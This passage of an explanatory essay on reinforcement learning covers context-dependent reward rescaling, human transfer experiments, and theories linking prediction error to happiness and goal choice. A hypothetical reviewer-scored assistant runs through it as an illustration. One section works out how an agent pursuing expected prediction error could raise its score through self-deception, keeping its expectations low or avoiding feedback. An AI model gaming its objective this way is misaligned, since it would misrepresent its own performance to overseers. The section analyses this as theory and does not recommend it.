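where R is the rescaled reward. V now settles at the average of R, and the original number r drops out.

### Three rules for rescaling

Researchers have proposed several formulas for R. *Centring on a reference point* subtracts the average reward of the context, V(s):

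R = r − V(s)

*Range adaptation* uses the lowest and highest rewards in the context:

R = (r − min)/(max − min)

*Divisive normalisation* divides each reward by the sum of the rewards available in the context:

R = r/Σr

Suppose two reviewers score the assistant's work. The strict one gives 1 point for quick work and 2 for careful work, and the generous one gives 8 and 9. The assistant does both kinds of work equally often for each reviewer while learning.

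| Rule | Strict, quick (1) | Strict, careful (2) | Generous, quick (8) | Generous, careful (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Range adaptation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divisive normalisation | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When the assistant chooses between quick and careful work for the same reviewer, every rule leads it to the right choice. But suppose it has to choose between careful work for the strict reviewer, which earns 2, and quick work for the generous one, which earns 8. Under full range adaptation, it has stored the 2 as 1 and the 8 as 0, so it takes the 2 and gives up 6 points. Divisive normalisation ranks the strict reviewer's 2 above even the generous reviewer's 9.

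Allowing for the reviewer's habits makes sense when judging which piece of work was better. But the assistant's reward is the score itself, so by that measure it has made a mistake.

The agents of Naik and colleagues avoided this problem because they subtracted one average from every reward. If the assistant did that here, it would subtract 5 from all four scores and get −4, −3, 3 and 4, which are in the right order. Subtracting 1.5 for one reviewer and 8.5 for the other causes the problem because it removes the difference between the reviewers. Williams's proof does not apply here, because once the assistant can choose its reviewer, a separate baseline for each reviewer depends on that choice.

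Centring and range adaptation look alike in the table only because each reviewer's scores for quick and careful work differ by 1 point. If a third reviewer gave 1 for quick work and 9 for careful work, centring would store −4 and +4, which preserves the larger gap, while range adaptation would again store 0 and 1.

### Partial adaptation

A learner might also mix the rescaled reward with one on a common scale. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* uses a formula of this kind, which applies range adaptation twice:

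R = (1 − w)(r − min over everything)/(max − min over everything) + w(r − min here)/(max − min here)

"Here" means the current set of options, and the weight w runs from 0 (no adaptation to the context) to 1 (full adaptation). The two reviewers' scores run from 1 to 9 overall, so the assistant would store these values:

| Weight w | Strict, quick (1) | Strict, careful (2) | Generous, quick (8) | Generous, careful (9) |
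|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With w at 0.25, the assistant undervalues the 8 but still prefers it to the 2. The preference flips when w passes 3/7, or about 0.43. If the generous reviewer gave only 3 or 4 points, the assistant would prefer the strict reviewer's 2 to the 3 once w passed 0.25. Partial adaptation therefore causes mistakes mainly between options with fairly similar absolute rewards, so each mistake loses less reward.

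### Testing options outside their original context

Experiments with losses gave the first evidence that people centre rewards in this way. Someone who learns to avoid a loss mostly gets 0, which is no reward on an absolute scale. Yet Palminteri and colleagues found in 2015 that people learn to avoid losses about as well as they learn to win money. They explained this by centring. Where losses are common, the context's average is below zero, so 0 counts as a gain.

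Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, added a difference in stakes. Sixty people repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, which came in four fixed pairs. Depending on the pair, they could win €1, win 10 cents, lose €1 or lose 10 cents, and the only other outcome was 0. The better symbol gave the better outcome 75 per cent of the time, and the worse symbol 25 per cent. People saw the result of each choice, and 40 of them also saw, on half the trials, what the other symbol would have given.

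People then took a transfer test, in which they saw every possible pairing of the eight symbols, including symbols from different contexts, and had to pick the more valuable one. They got no feedback, so they couldn't learn new values during the test. A learner with absolute values should have no difficulty with these pairings, whereas one with relative values should make predictable mistakes.

The next table shows the average payoff of each symbol, the value that a fully relative learner would store, and an equal mixture of the two. The relative learner counts the better outcome in each pair as 1 and the worse as 0.

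| Symbol | Average payoff in euros | Fully relative value | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €1, better | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Win €1, worse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Win 10 cents, better | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Win 10 cents, worse | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Lose 10 cents, better | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Lose 10 cents, worse | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Lose €1, better | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
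| Lose €1, worse | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Across all pairings, people chose the better 10-cent symbol 71 per cent of the time and the worse €1 symbol 41 per cent of the time, although the €1 symbol paid more than three times as much on average. They also tended to prefer the 10-cent symbol when the two appeared together. Bavard and colleagues report a similar reversal in which people sometimes preferred the better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair, which lost money on average, to the worse symbol from the 10-cent gain pair, which made money.

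A model that mixed absolute and relative rewards fitted the choices better than either extreme. People still generally preferred symbols from the gain pairs to those from the loss pairs, which a fully relative learner would not do. When Bavard and colleagues fitted the mixed model to the transfer choices, the weight on the relative part averaged 0.50. By the table's arithmetic, the better 10-cent symbol has a higher value than the worse €1 symbol once this weight passes about 0.26.

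Relative values helped people while the pairs stayed together. Suppose a learner chooses somewhat randomly, but picks the better of two options more reliably when their values are further apart. With absolute values, the gap is 50 cents in the €1 pair and only 5 cents in the 10-cent pair. A learner that picks the better €1 symbol 97 per cent of the time might pick the better 10-cent symbol only 58 per cent of the time, even though the odds are the same in both pairs. Rescaling removes this difference in accuracy. In the experiment, people did worse with the small stakes by only 10 percentage points on average in the group that saw only their own results, and by 5 in the other group.

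People whose values were more relative did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse on the transfer test. Differences in the weight accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the transfer test and 19 per cent on the 10-cent pairs. The absolute model predicted choices better in the first half of the learning trials, and the relative model predicted them better in the second half. People therefore seem to have begun with values close to the actual payoffs and rescaled them as they got to know each pair.

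The transfer errors also appeared in a much larger study by Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021), which had 800 participants, 100 in each of eight versions of the experiment. Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed it in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. In some pairs of symbols people could win 10 points or nothing, and in others 1 point or nothing. One symbol in each pair again had a 75 per cent chance of winning and the other 25 per cent. The crucial transfer choice was between a symbol that gave 10 points 25 per cent of the time and one that gave 1 point 75 per cent of the time. The first was worth 2.5 points on average and the second 0.75, but people chose the first only 42 per cent of the time.

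Molinaro and Collins also reanalysed Gold and colleagues' experiment on 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. When the better option from a loss pair appeared with the worse option from a gain pair, people chose the gain option only 40 per cent of the time.

*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* tested a version of the 10-point and 1-point task in several countries (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). A pooled sample of 561 people chose the better symbol about 80 per cent of the time during learning, whether the symbols differed by an average of 5 points or half a point. Relative learning would produce this result, but so would storing absolute values and magnifying small differences when choosing, and only the transfer test can separate the two explanations.

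Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, designed a task to distinguish range adaptation from divisive normalisation by varying the number of options in a context. Suppose one context contains options worth 14 and 50 points, and another contains options worth 14, 32 and 50. Range adaptation stores the 50-point option as 1 in both contexts. Divisive normalisation divides each value by the sum of the values in its context, so it stores the same option as 0.78 in the first and 0.52 in the second. The results supported range adaptation over divisive normalisation.

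Plain range adaptation does not explain why people chose the middle option of a set of three almost as rarely as the lowest one. It gives an option worth 50, in a set with options worth 14 and 86, a rescaled value of 0.5. Bavard and Palminteri accounted for the rare choices by raising the rescaled reward to a power fitted to people's choices. A power of 2, for example, lowers the middle option's value from 0.5 to 0.25. People also chose an option worth 86 more often than one worth 50, even when each was the best in its set. No version of full range adaptation explains this, because it stores both as 1.

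### A reward for picking the best available option

Molinaro and Collins propose that people don't rescale the reward at all. Instead, people reward themselves for reaching a goal, and in these experiments the goal is to pick the best available option. Their formula is

R = ω × g + (1 − ω) × r

where r is the actual reward, and g is 1 if the option gave the best outcome available and 0 otherwise. The weight ω sets how much the goal counts. The actual reward enters at its own level, on a scale that makes the largest reward worth as much as reaching the goal.

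With two reviewers and two kinds of work, this gives the same numbers as partial range adaptation. The strict reviewer's 2 is the best score available from that reviewer, so it gets the extra reward, but the generous reviewer's 8 doesn't. The formula is also equivalent to Bavard and colleagues' mixture for their 2018 experiment. To tell the two explanations apart, you need an option that stays in the same range but is the best available more often in one context than in another.

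Molinaro and Collins built an experiment around such an option. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol worth 14 points on average, a middle one worth 50 and a high one worth 86. People sometimes chose from all three symbols and sometimes from only two, and they always saw the points for every symbol on offer. The middle symbol appeared 20 times with only the low one in the first set, and 20 times with only the high one in the second. In each set, it also appeared 20 times with both of the others.

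Range adaptation should give both middle symbols a value of (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. On the goal-based account, people should value the first middle symbol more, because it is the best available option in half its appearances and the second never is. When the two appeared together, people chose the first 76 per cent of the time. They also rated the first at about 56 points and the second at about 39, although both were worth 50.

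Range adaptation could still explain this result if people treated each pair as its own context. The first middle symbol would then be at the top of its range when it appeared with the low one, and the second would be at the bottom of its range when it appeared with the high one. To test this, Molinaro and Collins ran a control study in which the unavailable symbol and its points stayed on the screen, so people could see that the set still had three members. They got the same pattern, as they did when they repeated the original experiment with 55 new people.

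The older data are less decisive. The analysis assigned 34 per cent of the 800 people in the 2021 study to the goal-based model, 19 per cent to range adaptation, and the rest to other models. In the 2018 study, range adaptation led slightly, by 52 per cent to 45. The goal-based model led by 83 per cent to 9 in the new experiment, but Molinaro and Collins had designed that experiment to distinguish the two models.

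The two accounts differ in what would have to change for the assistant to stop making the mistake. Under range adaptation, the 8 from the generous reviewer is rescaled to 0 before the assistant learns from it. On the goal-based account, the assistant still learns from the 8 as an 8, but it also wants to have made the best choice for that reviewer. If its goal were instead to collect as many points as possible from both reviewers, it should stop preferring the 2.

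### Repeated choices

A more recent explanation leaves the stored values alone. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that people tend to repeat what they have often chosen in the same context, whatever it paid. In their model, a person learns absolute values in the usual way and also keeps a repetition score B for each option. After every choice, B moves towards 1 for the chosen option and towards 0 for the others:

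B ← B + η(1 − B) if the person chose the option

B ← B + η(0 − B) if the person chose something else

The learning rate η sets how fast B changes, and the person chooses between options by comparing their V + B. Someone who always does careful work for both reviewers will have a high B for the strict reviewer's 2 and a low B for the generous reviewer's 8, so in the transfer test they may pick the 2 out of habit.

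Wagner and colleagues collected nine new data sets from 351 people and reanalysed six older ones. In several of the new tasks, people learned about two equally good options, each of which paid off about 70 per cent of the time. One was paired with a much worse option (an easy pair), and the other with an option that was only somewhat worse (a hard pair). People choose the better option more often in an easy pair. In the first transfer choice, 73 per cent preferred the option from the easy pair. Centring also predicts this preference, because that option beats its context's average by more.

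In another task, people saw the hard pair 50 times and the easy pair only 30 times, so they chose the good option from the hard pair more often overall. This time only 29 per cent preferred the good option from the easy pair. Centring can't explain the reversal, because that option still had the larger advantage over its context's average.

Plain range adaptation did not predict the results of another task. Two options each averaged 70 points, and each was the best in its own set of three, so range adaptation would give both a rescaled value of 1. But 74 per cent of people preferred the one whose alternatives were much worse. Overall, the repetition model fitted best in 12 of the 15 data sets and second best in the other three.

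Repetition may also explain the preference Molinaro and Collins found between the two middle symbols. People would have chosen a middle symbol often when the only alternative was worth 14, and seldom when the alternative was worth 86. Their experiment therefore distinguishes the goal-based account from range adaptation, but not from a habit of repeating choices.

The large 2021 study is harder for the repetition model to explain. B can't exceed 1, so with rewards measured in points, the option worth 0.75 can reach at most 1.75, still below 2.5. Bavard and her co-authors tried a habit term there and found that it couldn't explain the choices by itself. Wagner and colleagues reply that the term was too small relative to the points, and that the earlier model updated the habit only for the option the person chose. But they did not include the 2021 study in their reanalysis. Their model also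 fitted one pair of older data sets better when it ignored repetitions that people made because the best option was unavailable, which suggests that repetition alone doesn't fully explain the choices.

If the repetition model is right, the assistant may store the 2 and the 8 accurately and still choose the 2. But habit seems to affect ratings as well as choices. Wagner and colleagues found that people later gave higher ratings to the options they had chosen more often, even among equally good ones.

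### Whether later stages undo the rescaling

The main objection to treating adaptive coding as a distortion of value is that later stages in the brain may undo it, as Rustichini and colleagues argued in 2017. A rescaled signal is misleading only if whatever uses it lacks the scale. With range adaptation, a later stage could recover the original reward as

r = min + R × (max − min)

This gives 1 + 1 × (2 − 1) = 2 for the strict reviewer's careful work and 8 + 0 × (9 − 8) = 8 for the generous reviewer's quick work. With centring, the later stage would only have to add back each reviewer's average. Either way, the assistant must store the extra numbers and a record of which reviewer each piece of work belongs to. If it keeps only R, the strict reviewer's 2 and the generous reviewer's 9 both become 1, and no later calculation can recover the difference.

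The dopamine recordings are compatible with this kind of correction. The response to the juice was rescaled, but the response to the picture carried information about the expected amount, so the brain had both pieces of information, though at different moments. Recordings of adaptive coding therefore can't by themselves show that anyone will make bad choices.

The transfer errors are better evidence because they are choices, which come after any correction. If later stages fully restored the original rewards, people should not prefer an option worth 0.75 points to one worth 2.5. So in these experiments, either the correction is incomplete or something else, such as repetition, biases the choice after it.

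Full rescaling followed by a halfway correction produces the same values as rescaling only halfway. Choices therefore can't distinguish the two, and a weight of 0.50 fits both. Bavard and colleagues favour partial rescaling because brain imaging and recordings from single neurons in monkeys have found partly adapted values in the regions that represent value.

They also tested the idea that people store absolute values and rescale them only when they choose. This would explain why people learn nearly as well with 10 cents as with €1, but it wrongly predicts accurate choices in the transfer test. It also fitted the data worse than the mixture (an average score of 327 against 289, where lower is better). So the transfer errors probably don't come from rescaling at the moment of choice.

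The experiment did not label the pairs that served as contexts, and only half the participants could say afterwards that there had been four. Those who understood the structure better had values that were more relative. This makes sense if people need to recognise a context before they can rescale to it. Knowing the contexts is therefore not enough for people to correct their values back to the originals.

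Some evidence suggests that people can still use absolute values when a task requires them. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, when people first chose between two equally good options, about 65 per cent preferred the one that had differed more in value from the option it was paired with. Over all four presentations of the same choice, the preference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. People may have relied more on absolute values once they had to compare options from different pairs, though a loss of significance is weak evidence that the bias shrank.

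Molinaro and Collins describe two experiments that changed what people attended to. Hayes and Wedell interrupted the learning phase to ask some people how they felt about an option and others how much reward they expected from it. Those who estimated the reward showed less context dependence in the transfer test. Juechems and colleagues let people choose between options from different contexts, and their later choices depended less on the original contexts. An assistant that expected to choose between reviewers might likewise keep their scores on a common scale, but one that had only worked for one reviewer at a time would have had no reason to.

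## The view that agents come to pursue improvement itself

An assistant could store the 8 and the 6 accurately, on a common scale, and still care about doing better than it expected. On this view, the prediction error corrects the stored values and also becomes something the agent feels or seeks.

An agent can feel good about an improvement without seeking improvement. A runner may be pleased to beat her usual time even if she didn't go running to get that feeling. Some researchers identify happiness or joy with the prediction error without changing the agent's choices, while others change what the agent is trying to achieve.

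### Happiness defined as the error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each step as its temporal-difference error, δ. They set aside whether the agent is conscious. Their formal reason for not equating happiness with reward is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's problem in the never-ending tasks they consider. If the evaluator added 100 points to every score, it would be odd to call the assistant 100 points happier, because its errors would return to what they were once it had adjusted to the new scale.

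The definition has two parts. The payout is the reward minus the reward the agent expected, and the good news is the change in the future reward it expects. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, a passenger gets a free drink just before an announcement that the plane's engines have failed. The payout is positive but the news is terrible, so she is unhappy. If she had already expected a crash, the announcement would barely change her expectations, and she would be happy about the drink.

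An agent can be happy because it is lucky or because it was too pessimistic. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero, because it is not pessimistic and its luck averages out. An assistant whose client always gives a reward of 8 ends up with the same happiness as one whose client always gives 1.

An agent's average happiness can also fall below zero if it knows the best policy but doesn't always follow it. Suppose the assistant knows that careful work earns 8, but one time in ten it tries the quick method, which earns 6. If it compares each score with the 8 it could have had, its happiness is 0 nine times and −2 once, for an average of −0.2.

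The agent still chooses by value, and happiness is just a name for a quantity its learning rule already computes. Daswani and Leike say that an agent that explicitly tried to maximise its happiness would be "no longer a reinforcement learner". They suggest asking instead which environment would make a given learning algorithm happy.

### Joy that fades while the value stays

In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) proposes that joy in people and other animals is the manifestation of a positive prediction error, and distress of a negative one. He also proposes that hope and fear are the errors that arise when we imagine a possible future.

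This explains hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure or distress after a lasting change. Suppose you give someone flowers and they smile. The first smile is better than you expected, so you feel joy. After many bouquets you expect the smile, and the joy fades. If one day there is no smile, you feel distress. Neither the reward nor the stored value can explain this pattern, because each smile is as rewarding as the last, and the stored value rises and then levels off. Broekens also suggests that adults have weaker and less frequent emotions than children partly because they have less left to learn.

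In his theory, emotions are closely tied to action, but choices depend on action values. The prediction error changes the value of giving flowers, and that value determines whether you give them again. You may therefore keep giving flowers after the joy has mostly gone. He makes the same point about fear with the example of his wife holding their son beside a ravine. When she imagines a fall, she feels fear and the value of letting go drops, and she holds him because of that drop in value.

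Broekens thinks that machines with prediction errors only simulate emotions. In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) argues that the feeling and the computation are the same thing, and concludes that training current AI systems already produces experience. He reasons that learning needs a signal that distinguishes better from worse, and that we can't coherently separate this direction from how it feels. Many philosophers would reject the second claim, since a number can be negative without anything feeling bad.

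Berg's comparison also differs from r − V because it measures an outcome against the agent's goal rather than its prediction. He says an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it can feel bad without being surprised, because the penalty frustrates its goal. On this account, if the assistant's goal were a score of 8, a steady 6 could feel bad indefinitely, however well the assistant predicted it. His thesis is about what an agent feels, and it doesn't follow that the agent will choose actions to get more of that feeling.

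### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) treats the prediction error as something to pursue, to explain how agents choose their own goals. People adopt some very arbitrary goals and pursue them efficiently. For example, one man holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't choose its own goals because its designer gives it a fixed reward function.

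In Gershman's model, the agent picks a situation as its goal and gets a reward of 1 in that situation and 0 in any other. He calls the rule for picking goals a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own state, such as what it already knows how to do.

If the agent picked goals by their value, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could achieve. After solving a maze, it would stay at the exit or go back and solve the same maze again. Gershman wants the agent to lose interest in a goal once it has mastered it, and to move on to others within its reach. He also wants a rule that reuses what the learner already computes and that the agent can't easily satisfy by deceiving itself. His candidate is the expected discounted sum of future prediction errors:

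U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

where E means the average over what might happen. If the estimates stay fixed while we add up the errors, the intermediate ones cancel as before, and we get

U = V − V̂

Here V is the true value of pursuing the goal under the agent's policy, and V̂ ("V-hat") is the agent's estimate of it. Earlier formulas used V for the estimate.

Suppose the agent could achieve a goal with a true value of 0.8, but it currently estimates the value at 0.2. The expected prediction error is 0.6, so the goal is attractive. As the agent learns to reach the goal, its estimate rises to 0.8 and the expected error falls to 0. The goal then no longer attracts the agent, even though reaching it is as rewarding as before. A goal that the agent knows it can't reach also has an expected error of 0. The agent therefore prefers goals that are neither too easy nor too hard.

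This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent maximising the sum of its errors under fixed estimates acts exactly like one maximising reward. That result assumed a single starting estimate, which no choice could change. It still holds once the agent has picked a goal, so the agent pursues that goal efficiently. But when the agent compares goals, it subtracts a different estimate from each. The assistant made the same mistake when each method had its own baseline.

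Gershman therefore also proposes a mixture of value and expected error:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

In this formula, α is a weight between 0 and 1 rather than a learning rate. The agent weighs only value when α is 1 and only expected error when α is 0.

### What the mixture does to approval

Every goal in Gershman's basic model gives a reward of 1, but he notes that the framework extends to other rewards. Suppose the assistant treats careful work and quick work as two goals, worth 8 and 6 points of approval, and has learned both values perfectly. A new method would earn only 3 points, but the assistant expects 0 from it. The table shows how attractive each of the three is under the mixed objective.

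| Weight α | Careful (earns 8, expects 8) | Quick (earns 6, expects 6) | New method (earns 3, expects 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

With α at 0, the assistant is indifferent between 8 and 6 points. It predicts that careful work will earn more, but neither method would earn more than it predicts for that method. Any α above 0 makes it prefer 8 again, because it then compares 8α with 6α.

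A small α can lead the assistant to choose the new method even though it is the worst of the three. The new method starts out more attractive than careful work whenever α is below 3/8. With α at 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.5, the assistant's estimate for the new method rises to 1.5 after one try and 2.25 after two. The method's attraction falls from 3 to 1.8 and then to 1.2, which is less than the 1.6 for careful work, so the assistant returns to careful work and earns 8 again. Over the two tries, it earns 10 points less than it would have from careful work. If it always had another untried method, it might never return to careful work for long.

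The table assumes that the assistant can tell in advance that the new method will beat its expectation. But an agent that knows it will get 3 could simply raise its estimate to 3, leaving no positive error. Gershman recognises that the agent has to anticipate which goals will produce positive errors. It could do this with a second predictor, trained on past errors and separate from its value estimates. An ordinary prediction-error learner doesn't have such a predictor, but one existing algorithm, Positive Error Bias, learns an estimate of this kind for each action.

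### Whether such an agent would keep its expectations low

If the agent wants positive errors, it seems to have a reason never to learn. An assistant that gets 8 points every round but keeps expecting 0 has an error of 8 each time.

Gershman replies that the agent can't keep its errors positive by making everything rewarding, because it would soon expect the rewards and the errors would fall to 0. It also can't safely inflate its errors by learning more slowly, because it would then collect less value. Daswani and Leike give a similar reason why pessimism is a poor way to become happy. Suppose scores never fall below 1 and γ is 0.9, so even the worst possible future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the assistant fixed all its estimates at 5, its error after a score of r would be r + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = r − 0.5, which is always positive. But with the same estimate for everything, it would have no basis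 for choosing what to do.

Pessimism can also keep the agent from reaching rewards that would make it happy. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can keep getting 0, or accept −1 once to reach a place that pays 2 on every later step. If it expects slightly less than 0 from moving, it stays where it is and gets neither reward nor happiness. If it expects slightly more than 0, it moves, gets −1, and then has positive prediction errors until it learns what the new place is worth.

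These replies show that self-deception reduces the approval an agent earns, but it may still raise the agent's score. Under the mixed objective, an honest assistant that earns 8 points of approval and expects 8 scores 8α. Suppose a self-deceiving assistant expects 0 from both methods, so it picks between them at random. It earns 7 on average and subtracts nothing, so it scores 7, which is higher than the honest score whenever α is below 7/8. If deception damaged its work so badly that it earned only 1 point, it would score higher only when α was below 1/8. In general, expecting nothing raises the score if the agent still earns more than a fraction α of the approval it would earn honestly.

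Gershman's reply works best when α is high or when good performance depends heavily on accurate estimates. He suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and that this may affect how prone they are to self-deception. To deceive itself, an agent would also need some control over its estimates, perhaps by avoiding feedback. In his model, the agent can choose its goals but can't directly control how fast it learns.

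Gershman's theory predicts that an agent will avoid information when its estimates are too high, because it can expect a negative prediction error, but should seek information when its estimates are too low, because it can expect a positive one. As the agent learns from that positive error, its estimates rise and it has less reason to seek more information.

### Pigeons and children

In a 1974 experiment that Gershman discusses, Kendall let pigeons choose between two options. One always gave a reward after a white light. The other gave a reward half the time, after a green light, and nothing the other half, after a red light. The pigeons preferred the second option, but when the coloured lights no longer predicted the reward, they strongly preferred the sure reward.

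If the birds' estimates are accurate, pursuing expected prediction errors doesn't explain why they give up food, apparently for a green light that signals food. A bird that expects half a reward has an error of +0.5 at the green light and −0.5 at the red one, so its average error is 0. Gershman suggests that the delay between light and food makes the birds underestimate what they will get. But his formula explains their choice only if they underestimate the uncertain option by more than the sure one, and a general tendency to underestimate delayed rewards doesn't guarantee that.

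Gershman also cites experiments by Chu and Schulz with children aged four and five. When adults told the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When adults invited them to play a game to get a pencil, they tended to go for one they had to jump for. Children told to fetch some stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed a spiral on the floor. According to Gershman, the children chose goals whose outcomes would teach them about their own abilities. But they may just enjoy jumping, in which case an ordinary reward for jumping explains the result equally well.

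There is separate evidence that people prefer tasks on which they are improving, as the theory predicts. But Gershman says he has not fully developed his framework into a practical algorithm, and he leaves open whether it can predict in detail which goals people choose.

### Adding expectations and aspirations to the reward

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), tested in simulations whether comparisons help an agent collect more of an ordinary reward. They gave each agent a new reward made of three parts:

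f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

r is the actual reward, Q is the agent's stored value for the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights range from 0 to 1. The agent learns by the usual prediction-error rule, but with f in place of r. The designer judges the agent only by how much r it collects.

In the main experiments, the agent moved around a grid with walls, looking for food worth 1 point. A few squares were poisonous or hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level for each type of agent, using 100 versions of each grid. The table shows the average points collected by the best agent of each type.

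| Environment | Actual reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent goes to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent goes to a random square after eating | below 103 | below 103 | 103 | 130 |

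Aspirations improved the agent's results by 59 per cent in the first environment and about 100 per cent in the second. They helped because the agent started with a value of 0 for every square. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square gave a reward of −0.9 and soon had a negative value, so squares the agent hadn't tried looked better. The agent without an aspiration got 0 from an empty square and had no reason to prefer a new one, so it wandered until it came across the food. Starting with high values has a similar effect, though in further tests Dubey and colleagues found that it couldn't fully replace an aspiration.

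Comparison with expectations made hardly any difference by itself in the second environment, but it helped when the food moved. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stayed at the food came to value that square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and it took a long time to unlearn this value after the food disappeared. In a simplified version with an aspiration of 0.95, the aspiration alone lowered the value to 5, and adding the comparison with expectations lowered it to 1.04. The agent with both gave up on the empty square fastest and found the food again soonest.

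Rewarding an agent with r − Q doesn't have the same effect as Gershman's V − V̂. Suppose our assistant gets 8 points for a one-step task and learns from the reward 8 − Q. Its Q stops changing when Q = 8 − Q, which gives 4. For the method that earns 6, Q settles at 3. Both values are half the actual scores, but their order is right, so the assistant still prefers the method that earns 8. It also keeps getting a positive reward of 4 from that method, because Q predicts the reduced reward and stays below the actual score. This fits another finding of Dubey and colleagues, that when agents chose repeatedly among options with no movement between situations, the agent that compared rewards with expectations performed much like the ordinary one.

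They used such choices to study aspirations further. With ten options, one averaging 1 point and the others between −1 and 0.9, an agent with a fixed aspiration collected 4,649 points over 5,000 choices, compared with 4,384 for the ordinary agent. Raising the aspiration in steps increased the total to 4,796, but a standard exploration algorithm, which gives a bonus to options it has seldom tried, collected 4,876. When the rewards drifted constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration collected fewer points than one with no aspiration (30,880 compared with 32,220), and an agent with a steadily rising aspiration collected the most (34,609).

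### The costs of aspiring

Dubey and colleagues tentatively treat f as the agent's momentary happiness. On that reading, the agents that did best were often somewhat unhappy. Agents whose aspirations were too low were content but unsuccessful. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets +0.1 from every empty square, so it will probably never look for the food. When the rewards drifted, the agent whose aspiration kept rising collected the most points and became less and less satisfied.

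Sometimes the unhappiness brought no benefit. When all ten options averaged at least 0.87, the agent with a fixed aspiration earned 4,786 points and the agent without one earned 4,792. The agent with the aspiration received lower subjective rewards throughout without making better choices.

Aspirations could also make an agent avoid eating. In a simplified large grid, eating sent the agent back to the start. The start gave no food, so its value fell a little with each return, until the agent tried to avoid it. In one run, an agent standing next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Comparing rewards with expectations prevented this. Once the agent expected something negative at the start, getting 0 there exceeded its expectation, and the start's value stopped falling. Lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through also helped.

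The best aspiration level varied a lot between environments, from 0.9 in one where the agent could stay at the food to 0.001 in the large grid. The designer, rather than the agents, searched for these levels. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how an agent might set its own aspirations or learn them from others.

Most of the improvement in the stable environments therefore came from comparing rewards with a number the designer had chosen, rather than with the agent's own past. Comparison with the agent's past mattered most when the environment changed and the agent had to stop relying on what used to work.

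### An evolutionary reason for relative happiness

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, give another reason why a relative reward might be useful. They model happiness as a measuring instrument that helps an individual rank possible actions. Evolution plays the part of an employer designing an incentive scheme, with reproductive success as the result it "wants". (Of course evolution doesn't want anything, and the comparison is only a way of working out which traits would spread.)

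The argument assumes that happiness has a highest and a lowest level, and that the individual can't notice very small differences in it. The problem is then the same as for a neuron with a limited number of spikes. A scale wide enough for every possible outcome would make the difference between finding 6 and 8 pieces of fruit too small to notice, while a scale covering only 5 to 9 pieces would make it obvious.

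The narrow scale only works while you are likely to find between 5 and 9 pieces. If you move to a place where you can find 16 or 18, both amounts would give you the highest level of happiness. The scale has to move up for you to tell them apart, and then 8 pieces, which used to make you happy, would make you miserable. Happiness returns to its usual level because the reference point keeps adjusting to your circumstances.

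Rayo and Becker apply this reasoning to what motivates the individual. In an earlier draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, they describe happiness as an innate incentive mechanism that natural selection has shaped to make people seek goals that favour reproduction.

Their account also explains why people compare themselves with others, which r − V alone doesn't. The best reference point uses any information about what an individual could achieve, including their own past results and those of others in similar circumstances. If your neighbours find 18 pieces of fruit and you find 8, that suggests you could do better. Habit and envy would then both result from the same process.

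The argument depends on the limits, though. A computer that stores rewards as ordinary numbers can register very small differences, so a designer has less reason to give it a moving scale. Dubey and colleagues consider their explanation complementary, because their agents benefited from comparisons even though nothing limited how finely they could tell rewards apart.

### Where the comparison comes from

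None of these models shows that an agent learning from prediction errors about a fixed reward comes to seek those errors. Daswani and Leike define happiness as the prediction error but don't change how the agent chooses. In Broekens's model, too, the agent chooses by its stored values. Gershman includes the expected error in the rule for choosing goals, and Dubey and colleagues include comparisons in the reward. Rayo and Becker argue that natural selection builds such comparisons into the reward.

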